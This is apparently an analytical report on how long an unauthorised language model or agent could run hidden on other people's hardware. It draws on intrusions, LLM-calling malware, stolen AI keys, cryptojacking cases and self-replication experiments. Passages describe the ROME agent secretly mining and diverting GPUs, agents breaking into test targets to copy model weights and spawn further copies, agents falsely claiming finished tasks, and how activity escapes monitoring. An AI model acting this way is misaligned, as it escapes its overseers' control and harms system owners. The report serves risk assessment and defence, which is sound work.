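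The group typically got in through a flaw in a firewall or similar device and then looked for administrators' passwords. After that it relied mainly on valid accounts and rarely used malware. Because passwords change, it came back for new ones. In one network it probably copied the central database of accounts from three servers over four years, and in another it took the database twice in nine months.

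Volt Typhoon did very little between these visits. CISA reports minimal activity once the group had legitimate accounts, and security companies also saw it go quiet after taking passwords. It stayed unnoticed partly because it used legitimate tools and partly because it used almost no computing power, storage or bandwidth. Its five years are therefore good evidence of how long access can last, but little evidence of how long a heavy workload could run.

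CISA advises organisations to turn on application, access and security logs and store them in a central system. Central storage matters because Volt Typhoon selectively deleted logs on the machines it controlled. The agencies also published a joint guide to hunting for living off the land, according to TSA (2024), the US agency for transport security. The guide recommends recording what each account and tool normally does and looking for departures from it. Such a record would also help detect a language model, since an account that had never used a GPU would stand out when it started to.

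### Inference software that is already installed

Many companies have already installed software for running language models, such as vLLM or Ollama. If an intruder starts the two-GPU model in a company's own copy of vLLM, a security scanner finds only a program that the company chose to install. But the model's weights still take up 119 gigabytes of disk space and nearly fill the memory of two GPUs.

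An intruder could also send requests to a model that the owner has already loaded, which would avoid downloading a model and using more GPU memory. The extra work would still use electricity, but eight hours of it each night on a single H100 would add at most 4.8 kilowatt-hours, which few companies would notice. However, the inference software can log each request, and eight hours of requests while the office is closed would be easy to spot in the log.

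Malware has already used AI tools on victims' machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes QUIETVAULT, which Google had seen in real operations. The program stole developers' access tokens and then used AI tools installed on the same computer to search for more secrets. In November 2026, Google reported that a suspected North Korean group had altered the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that starting it triggered the download of a backdoor, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The intruders used the assistant as a restart trigger, much like a startup entry, and did not need it to produce any text.

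In September 2026, Google said that UNC6508, an espionage group with alleged links to China, was suspected of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This kept the group's requests away from the companies that monitor commercial AI services, SiliconANGLE reports. The group had earlier kept access to some research networks for more than a year, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The case suggests that some intruders already think a model is worth the extra hardware, though the earlier access doesn't show that a model ran unnoticed for a year.

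### Malware that calls a hosted model

Most people who use a language model send text to a company's servers, which run the model and send text back. Software does the same through an API, an interface for programs, using a key that identifies the account to charge. Malware can use an API too, so the infected machine needs an internet connection but no GPU or model weights.

Google first saw malware query a language model in a live operation in June 2025. APT28, the Russian group that ESET calls Sednit, used a program named PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program sent requests through Hugging Face to an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, received commands for collecting documents and system information, and ran them. The model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but it didn't have to be stored on the victims' computers.

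Google has since described several similar programs. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, and the May 2026 edition describes PROMPTSPY, which ESET discovered.

| Program | Date | What it requests from the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | June 2025 | Commands for collecting documents and system information | In use against Ukraine |
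| PROMPTFLUX | June 2025 | New versions of its own code | Experimental, and unable to compromise a machine |
| HONESTCUE | September 2025 | Code that downloads and runs another program | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Described in May 2026 | Where to tap and swipe on an Android phone | Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it |

Two of these programs used a model to help with persistence. PROMPTFLUX was designed to save each rewritten copy of itself in the Windows Startup folder, which is an old persistence method. PROMPTSPY sent a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and used the replies to keep itself in the list of recent apps. In both cases the part that had to persist was small, and the model ran on Google's servers.

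The hosted model added little to some of this malware. PROMPTSTEAL's developers could have written its commands in advance, as developers of spying tools have done for decades. The model had a larger role in later cases. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a backdoor that used a hosted model to reason through its instructions and then ran commands on the compromised machine.

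In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder set up a group of AI agents in a victim's cloud system and stole thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In September, Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. By November, Google had linked activity against French websites to a framework that could find and exploit flaws without human involvement, Hindustan Times reports. These cases show agents becoming more independent, but a six-hour campaign doesn't show whether an agent could keep working for months.

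### Stolen access to paid models

Google describes the cost of good models and powerful hardware as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Attackers can avoid this cost by stealing someone else's access, which security companies call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November with Mandiant, reports that victims have faced fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. SecurityBrief reports that underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during the year.

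Some charges for stolen AI access passed $100,000 in a single day, and total losses at some organisations reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). One thief supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that sells access to leading models for about $60 a month. The thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

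Most organisations would soon notice a bill like that. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying that cryptojacking consumes resources more gradually than LLMjacking. Google still expects criminals to prioritise LLMjacking over cryptojacking, because reselling stolen access is so lucrative.

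A single agent would cost its victim much less than a resale business would, but the victim could still notice it. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, an agent that sends a 100,000-token conversation a thousand times a day would cost $300 a day before any discount for repeated text. A small company would probably see that on its next bill, but one that already spends heavily on AI might need a separate spending limit for each key to catch it.

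Stolen cloud access can also give an intruder hardware. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case, investigated by Mandiant, in which an intruder used an exposed access token to enter a company's Google Cloud account. The intruder created another account with its own key so that they could return, which is a conventional persistence method. They then requested a larger GPU allowance and ran several large machines. This meant they didn't have to find unused GPU memory, but the new machines appeared in the company's cloud records and on its bill.

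### Model servers open to the internet

Some model servers accept requests from anyone, so an intruder can use them without a stolen key. Ollama normally takes requests only from the computer it runs on, but whoever runs it can open it to the internet, sometimes without realising what that allows. SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, looked for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries.

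Most of the servers were not reliably available. More than a third appeared in only one observation, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. Within that core, SentinelLABS identified 5,000 capable servers that were online 87% of the time on average. If an agent could use either of two such servers, and they failed independently, at least one would be available about 98% of the time. Using either of two servers is much easier than splitting a model across eight machines, where the failure of any one machine stops the model.

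The models on these servers were mostly small. The most common size range was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most versions were compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so a typical model's weights would take up 7 gigabytes or less. An agent that depended on these servers would have to use models less capable than the one-GPU model. But nearly half the servers advertised support for tools, which lets a model use other software as well as write text.

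The survey counted reachable servers and did not measure how many had uninvited users. An owner might notice a stranger's requests because the computer slows down or its fan gets louder, but a home user is unlikely to read the server's logs. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of up to 19% of the servers, which makes it harder to warn their owners. No company can switch all of these servers off, although each owner can easily close their own.

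### What survives when the model changes

An agent consists of the model's weights and a set of files, and either can survive without the other. The files contain the agent's instructions, its notes on earlier work, and the programs it uses as tools. At each step, the agent's software sends the model the instructions and the relevant notes, and the reply determines what the agent does next. The weights don't change between requests, so anything the agent learns during a job has to be in the files or in the text that the software resends.

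These files can be tiny, since two hundred thousand words of English take up about 1.2 megabytes, less than one twenty-thousandth the size of the one-GPU model at 8 bits. The files would fit easily in the 32-megabyte firmware chip that was far too small for any of the three example models, though keeping them in an ordinary backup would be simpler. The tools take up more space, but many are small scripts or programs that anyone can download again.

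Google found a set of such files on an attacker's exposed server. The set contained agent instructions, a knowledge file and a memory directory for a system called Recon, which managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, according to Help Net Security. Some were keys for AI services. If one provider had closed the attacker's account, the same files might have worked with another provider's model.

It is debatable whether the same AI system would survive if a different model took over its notes. The argument against is that training stores a model's abilities and habits in its weights, including its tendency to refuse certain requests. A weaker model with the same notes might be unable to follow the plan, and a more cautious one might refuse to continue. On this view, the new model is a different system using the first one's records.

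The opposing argument is that the same operation continues after the model changes. The agent uses the same stolen passwords and resumes the same plan where it stopped, so the victim has no reason to care that a different model now writes the commands. Even an agent that never changes models needs notes to resume its plan, because the model begins each request with only the text it receives. PROMPTFLUX requested the newest version of a particular Gemini model, so Google could have replaced the weights without anyone changing the malware.

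Much of the disagreement comes down to where the agent's goal is stored. A criminal's agent has its goal in its instructions, so the goal survives a change of model as long as the new model is willing and able to pursue it, and the victim faces the same intrusion either way. A rogue model, in the sense that worries AI safety researchers, would have acquired its goal in training. It could write that goal down for a different model to pursue, but that model would have to agree, so this is a much weaker form of survival than keeping its own weights.

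In an intermediate case, an agent loses one key and reconnects to the same commercial model with another. It still has the same files and runs on the same weights, even though it never had a copy of the weights. It would survive in full until the provider retired the model or blocked the new key. Evaluators therefore need to test more than whether a model can steal its weights, and RepliBench already does this to some extent.

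### Who can cut the agent off

Using someone else's model solves the hardware problem, but the model's provider or owner can log the agent's requests, charge for them, refuse them or cut off access.

Logs can contain details that the intruder did not mean to disclose. An Iranian group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. Refusals are less dependable than logs, because some attackers have obtained help by lying about their purpose.

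Cutting off an agent's access to a model can disable it without anyone touching the infected machine, but the agent's files stay there, so defenders also have to remove them. PROMPTSPY's operators could send it a new Gemini key remotely, so closing one account would not necessarily have ended the intrusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that some groups also pool many accounts, and it recommended that providers look for the network patterns of the services that combine them.

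How much control anyone has depends on where the model is running:

| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | Who can stop the model's work | What the intruder then needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial provider, through a stolen key | The provider; the victim sees usage and charges | The provider or the victim | Another key |
| The victim's own model server | The victim, if logging is on | The victim | Another server that accepts requests |
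| A stranger's open server | Its owner, if logging is on | Its owner, or sometimes the hosting company | Another open server |
| The victim's cloud, with weights the intruder installed | The victim, after finding the model | The victim or the cloud provider | Another GPU machine and a copy of the weights |

Google suspects UNC6508 of using the arrangement in the last row. It avoids a commercial AI provider's monitoring but brings back all the hardware requirements of the earlier sections. Criminals often seem to prefer accepting the monitoring to avoid those requirements. Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own independent model, relied on commercial ones, according to the February report by Google Threat Intelligence Group. The worm that Guan and colleagues built in Toronto combined the two approaches, with infected GPU machines running the model for weaker ones.

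The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why it matters where a model runs. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched them for a cybersecurity test in its sandboxes, which are meant to isolate programs from other systems. Hugging Face could block the agents' access and repair its own servers, but it could not switch off the models behind the attack. OpenAI could do that by ending the test runs. Many runs did end on 12 July, but METR does not know why, so this is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the attack and stopped it.

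## Hidden cryptocurrency mining, the closest precedent

For years, intruders have run heavy computing jobs on other people's machines, usually to mine cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking, as this kind of mining is called, is the best real-world evidence on how long someone could hide a language model on someone else's machine, although mining places different demands on the hardware.

Mining is a repetitive search. A cryptocurrency such as Monero keeps a public record of payments, and people earn new coins by helping to extend it. A miner's computer combines the latest payments with an arbitrary number, computes a hash and checks whether the result falls below a target. It almost never does, so the computer tries another number, usually hundreds or thousands of times a second. Most miners join a pool, which pays them for near misses as proof of work done. Their income is therefore roughly:

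expected income = attempts per second × seconds of mining × payment per attempt

According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Monero suits intruders because its designers made mining practical on ordinary processors and payments hard to trace. An intruder can earn a little from almost any computer, and more by infecting many.

### ShadowRay

The mining cases most relevant to language models involve Ray, free software that spreads an AI program across many machines. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* explains that organisations use Ray to train, adjust and run models. The machines that run Ray could therefore often run a language model too. A developer submits a job to a group of machines (a cluster), and Ray assigns parts of the job to machines with enough free capacity.

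Ray's developers designed it for closed networks, so it did not check who was submitting a job. Some organisations left their clusters open to the internet, which let strangers submit jobs. The developers said this was a misuse of Ray and did not issue a direct fix. Because they disputed that it was a flaw, it did not appear in security scans, according to VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads*.

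On 26 March 2024 the security firm Oligo Security disclosed that intruders had been using these open clusters, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the activity from September 2023 to March 2024, about seven months, and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals among the sectors affected. According to Oligo's later summary, the intruders took over thousands of servers, ran miners on them, and stole passwords and data.

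### ShadowRay 2.0

Oligo looked at Ray again in November 2025, after noticing that some Oligo customers used it. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by different intruders who used the same weakness. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the campaign could have begun in September 2024, about 14 months before they found it.

The number of victims is unknown. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, up from a few thousand in 2024, but this count includes servers the intruders may not have taken over. Some of the servers were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Many of the others belonged to start-ups, research laboratories and companies running AI in the cloud.

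The intruders mined Monero, mainly on ordinary processors, and later added GPU mining software. They also set up one program to mine another currency, Zano. They looked for clusters with NVIDIA GPUs, especially A100s, the card that can run the one-GPU model. Renting an A100 costs $3 to $4 an hour, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz.

The largest cluster they describe had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. That is roughly $3,000 a year per machine, or 34 cents an hour, so most probably had no A100. Machines without one were useful to a miner but would have run even the one-GPU model slowly, if at all.

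The operators limited and disguised their load, but not consistently. Most machines in the thousand-machine cluster had their processors fully occupied. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report whether the owner had noticed. If the owner hadn't, the miner survived there because nobody was watching rather than because it was well hidden.

The evidence for GPU mining is less direct. On one cluster, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use while Ray reported no GPU activity, and they concluded that a miner was hidden there. That is plausible because they had found the intruders' mining software on the cluster. But an idle language model also fills GPU memory, so a defender who sees the same pattern on an AI cluster should check which program is using the memory before assuming it's a miner.

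Lumelsky and Elbaz found the campaign through the same exposed control panels that had let the intruders in. The panels listed all submitted jobs, including the intruders' own. The mining programs came from GitLab, a public code-sharing site, where the researchers could watch the operators revise them. GitLab removed the operators' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub removed them on 17 November, but they were back within two hours.

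Several criminal groups were competing for the same clusters, and they often shut down each other's miners along with the owners' legitimate jobs, which is likely to alert the owners. An unauthorised language model on such a cluster would have to survive other intruders as well as the owner.

### Supercomputers in 2020

Scientific supercomputers are supervised much more closely than a forgotten Ray cluster, but in May 2020 at least a dozen across Europe shut down after intrusions, according to the BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*. The intruders used researchers' stolen login details and moved from one centre to the next, since scientists often have accounts at several. The security team at the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), which links research computing centres, said the purpose was to mine cryptocurrency on the machines' ordinary processors.

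The evidence for mining is patchy, although news outlets widely reported this as a mining campaign. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* notes that EGI described two incidents that might not be connected. In one, the affected machines contacted a mining pool, according to Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020). In the other, the intruders used a program that deleted their traces from logs. EGI (2020) later said mining malware had affected the supercomputers only "in some instances".

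The University of Edinburgh, which ran the British national supercomputer ARCHER, called reports that mining had taken place "incorrect", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz computing centre near Munich, called mining an unproven hypothesis. He said his staff would immediately notice a sudden rise in power use or a large unannounced transfer of data out of the centre.

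He may be right about heavy loads, and monitoring power use could also expose a language model. Monitoring outgoing data would not catch the download of its weights. But the first break-ins at European centres dated from the start of the year, so intruders apparently had access somewhere for months before the shutdowns. Those months, like Volt Typhoon's five years, are better evidence that access can go unnoticed than that heavy computing can. Where the intruders did mine, they timed their software to avoid notice, according to SiliconANGLE (2020).

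ARCHER's supplier, Cray/HPE, detected the intrusion by recognising traces of an exploit that another site had warned it about, rather than from the machine's load (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*). ARCHER stayed offline from 11 to 21 May while staff reset every password and key and restored the machine's own disks to an earlier state. A similar warning would work equally well against an intruder who had installed a language model, because it concerns how the intruder got in, not what they ran.

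### Insiders

An insider who mines on an employer's machine doesn't need to break in, so there may be no exploit to detect. Insiders also know which machines sit idle and who checks them. *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack* (Paul, 2020) quotes Jake Moore of the security company ESET as saying that an insider had been responsible in every earlier case of mining malware on supercomputers.

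Hidden mining also happens on smaller university computers. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) reports that researchers found about three machines mining Monero and Bitcoin at their university in January and February 2018. The paper does not identify who was responsible. When the researchers recreated the mining in a laboratory, the machines produced less network traffic than computers doing ordinary work, so a network team looking for unusually heavy traffic would have missed them.

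*Malware incident* (Pooyan, 2024) describes a miner that lasted only about two days at another university. In February 2024 Pooyan, an administrator, noticed that a laboratory computer was unusually busy. The program had the name of an ordinary system process that manages memory, so Pooyan first treated it as a memory problem and adjusted the computer's settings. The cause was a miner using the whole processor. It had probably got in by guessing the password of a test account. The case shows that an administrator can notice a load without recognising an intrusion, even on a single computer that somebody checks.

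### The agent that mined during training

In one case, researchers affiliated with Alibaba were training an AI agent called ROME to carry out programming and other tasks with software tools when it tried to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that ROME also diverted GPUs from its own training and opened a hidden connection to an outside server.

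The researchers learned of the activity from the training servers' firewall, which reported a burst of violations early one morning, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled mining. They first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the alerts coincided with the agent using tools and running code.

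ROME was in effect an insider, because it already had permission to run programs on machines with GPUs. Heavy use was normal on those machines, so its load alone was unlikely to raise suspicion, but its network traffic stood out. The mining might have gone unnoticed for longer if the firewall had permitted all outgoing connections, or if the team had dismissed the first alert as a configuration error.

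The case is weak evidence about an AI system keeping itself running. ROME used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, not to run a copy of itself, and its own model was already running with the researchers' permission. The model has about 30 billion parameters, which take up about 30 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so a copy could have fitted on one 80-gigabyte card. Copying the weights there and starting the model would have been much harder. The account also comes from the developers and includes no figures for how many GPUs the agent diverted or for how long.

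### What gave the miners away

The table leaves out the university machines from 2018 and includes the supercomputers, even though mining took place on only some of them.

| Case | Hardware | Duration | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay | Thousands of Ray servers | About seven months for the whole campaign | Investigation by an outside security firm |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Ray clusters, some with A100 GPUs | Possibly 14 months for the whole campaign | The intruders' jobs, visible in open control panels |
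| European supercomputers | Ordinary processors | Months of access; length of mining unknown | At ARCHER, traces of a known exploit |
| Laboratory computer | One ordinary processor | About two days | High processor use |
| ROME | GPUs on training servers | Not reported; alerts recurred over several runs | Firewall alerts |

None of these cases came to light through a power meter, a temperature reading or an electricity bill. This suggests that often nobody monitors physical signals, which are the hardest for an intruder to falsify. Those signals may still expose miners in cases that are never published, since a company that discovers a miner from its bill may remove it and tell nobody, while security firms have a commercial reason to publish large campaigns.

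Some of these discoveries would not have happened if the payload had been a language model. ROME would have produced no mining traffic, although its hidden connection might still have set off the firewall. The laboratory's administrator noticed the miner because of its processor use, so he might have missed a model running mainly on a GPU. But the job records in the Ray control panels and the exploit traces on ARCHER would have been just as useful.

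A more serious problem is that researchers can count only discovered cases. Suppose 100 machines have hidden miners, and their owners find 80 of them within a week and never find the other 20. Every published case would then show a stay of a week or less, even though a fifth of the miners were still running. Looking at more published cases would not correct the error. Campaigns that researchers find after a year show that long stays are possible, but not how common they are.

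Experiments can help a little because the experimenter knows about every miner. *The Risks of WebGL* (2019) describes a test in which participants left a web page open while it mined in the background, using the CPU for some participants and the GPU for others. Only a few people in the GPU group reported noticing any effect. The participants were using their computers for other things and had no monitoring tools, so the result applies better to homes than to data centres. Still, it suggests that many brief episodes of GPU mining are never discovered.

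### Mining and inference compared

The right-hand column below assumes the one-GPU model at 8 bits per parameter, the easiest of the three example models to hide.

| | Mining Monero | Running the one-GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Payload size | A few megabytes | 27 GB of weights, plus inference software |
| Memory | About 2 GB of ordinary memory | 27 GB plus the attention cache, preferably on a GPU |
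| Interruption | Loses almost no work | Loses the cache, and possibly the current step of a job |
| Many weak machines | Each one adds to the total | Each one must hold a whole copy, or the model must be split |
| Network pattern | Small, regular messages to a pool | One large download, then text when there is work |
| Partial output | Worth a proportionate share of the income | Sometimes worth nothing |

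Mining tolerates interruptions well because each attempt is independent of the last. If an owner restarts a machine, the miner starts again with the latest payments and loses a few seconds of work. An agent running on a language model can save its notes and the text so far, so it does not have to start the whole job over. But it has to reload the weights, which can take many minutes, then reprocess the saved text to rebuild the cache.

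The value of partial output depends on the task. Half an hour of mining earns, on average, half as much as an hour, but half of a computer program written by a language model may do nothing. Other language model tasks are easier to divide. If an intruder wants summaries of 1,000 stolen documents, the first 500 are useful even if the intruder loses access to the machine before the rest are ready.

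In practice, mining and running a language model differ most in how slowing the program down affects them. By the income formula above, a miner at half speed earns half as much, and a second machine at half speed makes up the loss, so an intruder with thousands of machines can accept a low income from each. Slowing down also reduces the processor time, electricity and heat that an owner might notice, and the miner already uses little memory.

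A language model running at half speed also produces half as much text, but it still occupies all of its memory because the weights have to stay loaded. At its maximum speed of 74 tokens per second on an A100, the one-GPU model needs 11 minutes to write the 50,000 tokens of the example job. At half speed it needs nearly 23 minutes and holds at least 27 gigabytes of the card's memory throughout. If the owner runs a job that needs that memory, the job will fail at either speed.

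Adding a second machine helps a language model less than it helps a miner. The second machine needs its own 27 gigabytes of free memory, and two copies running at half speed do two jobs slowly instead of one job at full speed. That works for sorting documents, but not for a single long task in which each step depends on the one before.

Weak machines are also better suited to mining than to running a language model. If a hundred old office computers each mine at a hundredth of a server's speed, together they earn as much as the server. If none of them has 27 gigabytes of free memory, none can run a complete copy of the one-GPU model on its own. The model can be split between them over a network, but then losing one machine can stop the others, whereas a mining campaign that loses one machine in a hundred loses about 1% of its income.

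### Where a model might be less conspicuous

A language model could be harder to detect than a miner in one respect. A miner earns money only while it runs, so its operator has a reason to run it day and night. A model might be needed for only an hour a day. By the earlier estimates, an H100 on that schedule uses less than a fifth as much electricity as one that runs at full power all day. A defender who looks only for sustained load could overlook the model. The model would still occupy GPU memory for the other 23 hours, unless the operator unloaded it and reloaded it for each job.

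A language model's software also looks less suspicious than a miner. Of 65 security products that checked one of the ShadowRay 2.0 miners, 28 flagged it, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz. These products would be even less likely to flag a legitimate program such as vLLM. GitLab and GitHub could remove the miners' files because the files were malicious, but the weights of an open model are on public sites legitimately, and nobody would take them down because one intruder had used them.

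An intruder may also need far fewer machines to run a language model than to mine cryptocurrency. Mining usually earns less than the hardware would cost to rent, so it is profitable only when someone else pays, and even then a criminal needs many machines to make much money. The ShadowRay 2.0 operators therefore kept spreading to new clusters, and each new victim was another chance to be found. A spy who wants a model to search stolen files might need only one GPU for a week. Outside researchers would be much less likely to discover that, though the GPU's owner would be just as likely to notice.

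### How far the precedent goes

ShadowRay 2.0 is strong evidence that heavy computing isn't always detected quickly. Intruders used expensive AI hardware, sometimes at full load, in a campaign that may have lasted more than a year. The owners were organisations that use AI, so at least some of them presumably knew how to read a GPU's memory use, but that evidently didn't mean anyone was checking.

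The campaign may have lasted 14 months, but that doesn't show how long a miner stayed on any one machine. If owners removed each miner after two weeks and the operators kept finding new clusters, the campaign could have continued for just as long. There is much less evidence about individual machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz observed a remote connection on one machine that had been open for 22 hours, and the laboratory miner lasted about two days. Neither figure is a typical stay, but these cases don't establish that any miner ran continuously on one GPU for months.

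That distinction matters more for a language model than for a miner. A mining operator can lose machines every day and still make money as long as new ones replace them. Someone running a small open model could also replace lost machines by downloading the model again, but each replacement would need a suitable GPU and a transfer of at least tens of gigabytes at 8-bit precision. The precedent therefore reasonably supports the possibility that a one-GPU model could run for a while on a neglected AI cluster, and that an operator with many such clusters could keep copies running somewhere.

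Hidden cryptocurrency mining gives very little support to the idea that a trillion-parameter model could run unnoticed. Monero miners can use any amount of spare capacity they find, while the model needs four of the most expensive GPUs on the market, connected to each other and almost empty at the same time. No miner in these cases depended on finding a set of GPUs like that.

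## Experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines

Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents access to laboratory machines and told them to set up working copies of a language model elsewhere. This work studies language models more directly than the mining cases, in which the payload was never a language model. The researchers measured how often agents succeeded at several of the steps that an unauthorised model would have to complete.

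### Testing the steps one at a time

*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, splits autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, setting the model up on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence. It defines persistence as keeping access to the new machines and avoiding a return to human control for extended periods, so the term also covers stealth.

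The persistence tasks were narrower than that definition. In the institute's published example, the agent had to build a system for controlling a network of machines, following a fixed specification. Such a system would help an agent keep its access, but building one doesn't show that the access would last a month.

The institute tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 groups, and on 9 when the institute used only the hardest versions of the tasks. The scoring was generous because it measured the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 7% of the time would score 52% if its attempts were independent.

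Models did well on clearly defined tasks, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud provider. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up robust, lasting copies of an agent from scratch. Some failures were poor evidence about ability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

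The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers 11 of the 20 groups, shows success rates on them rising from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. But models were still worst at setting themselves up on new machines and keeping access to them, the two abilities that matter most for persistence.

The AI Security Institute considered models unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions at that time, and had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. It has since tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on other abilities, but no post title on its blog up to late October 2026 mentions new replication results.

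RepliBench tests each step of self-replication separately. The AI Security Institute argues that a model that fails some of these tests probably can't replicate on its own, but does not claim that a model that passes them all could. In the real world, an agent would have to complete the steps in order, and each step would depend on what the agent had done in earlier ones.

### Copying a whole model

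Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do, combined several of these steps in May 2026. Most of their runs used two containers on a GPU server. One held the agent, and the other ran a small web application with a vulnerability the researchers had planted. The agent had to take over the second container and install a model there, and a run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

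The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied the two-GPU model's weights instead, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own models' weights private. The study's highest success rate, 29 of 36 runs (81%) for Claude Opus 4.6, therefore measures how often Claude could install another developer's model. To copy itself, a Claude model would first have to obtain its own weights, and it might need much more hardware to run them.

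These rates exclude runs in which the agent refused to take part. The two-GPU model refused in 77 of 124 runs, the one-GPU model in 11 of 59 and Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate from 19% to 7% for the two-GPU model, from 33% to 27% for the one-GPU model and from 81% to 72% for Opus 4.6.

Leaving refusals out makes sense for assessing the risk from criminals, who can remove them from an open-weight model with further training, but less sense for assessing the risk of a model acting on its own initiative, because a tendency to refuse would be a real obstacle. The experiment can't show how much this would hinder such a model, because the researchers told every agent to make the copy.

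### Between having the weights and running the model

The researchers recorded how far each run got. The table shows six of the ten models they tested, counting only runs without a refusal.

| Agent | Model it copied | Runs | Gained full control of the target | Had the weights there | Started the inference software | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-GPU model | Itself | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
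| Two-GPU model | Itself | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Two-GPU model | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two-GPU model | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Two-GPU model | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | Two-GPU model | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The one-GPU model got its weights onto the target in 27 runs but started the inference software in only 16 of them. The two-GPU model failed earlier. After gaining control, it was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, so that neither agent would fill its context window, but it did this in only 15 of 30 runs. The second agent found the model's files in 12 runs and copied them in 9, and all 9 copies worked.

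Almost none of Opus 4.6's runs failed before the last step, where five copies started but never responded. Opus 4.5 had the same problem far more often. GPT-5 took control of the target in 45 of 47 runs and transferred the weights, which were more than a hundred gigabytes, in 20, but never got the model to start.

The commercial models broke into these weak targets easily, and most of the difference between older and newer versions came from installing and starting the model. Air and colleagues attributed most of the open-weight models' failures after the second agent started to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for text, not to a lack of ability. Better agent software could fix both problems, so success rates could rise even without better models.

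Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. The same method could restore weights deleted in a clean-up if the network allowed the download.

### Copies that make further copies

The researchers also tested whether a new copy could repeat the process. They saved the state of a target machine to which the model had successfully copied itself, restarted it as the attacker and gave it a different target. The two-GPU model's copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs against the second target, less than half the original's rate against the first target. Copies of those copies succeeded in 6 of 94 runs against the third target or an alternative to it.

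At these rates, a chain of three new copies would succeed about once in a thousand tries if each copy gets one attempt and the attempts are independent. Copies that can keep trying would succeed much more often. All the copies had the same weights and the targets were different, so the falling rates don't show that the copies were getting worse.

The one-GPU model completed such a chain in the four-country test, which used virtual machines rented from three providers. The researchers gave the first machine one instruction and did not intervene again. Three new copies were running 2 hours and 41 minutes later, an average of 54 minutes per copy, including the break-in, transfer and start-up.

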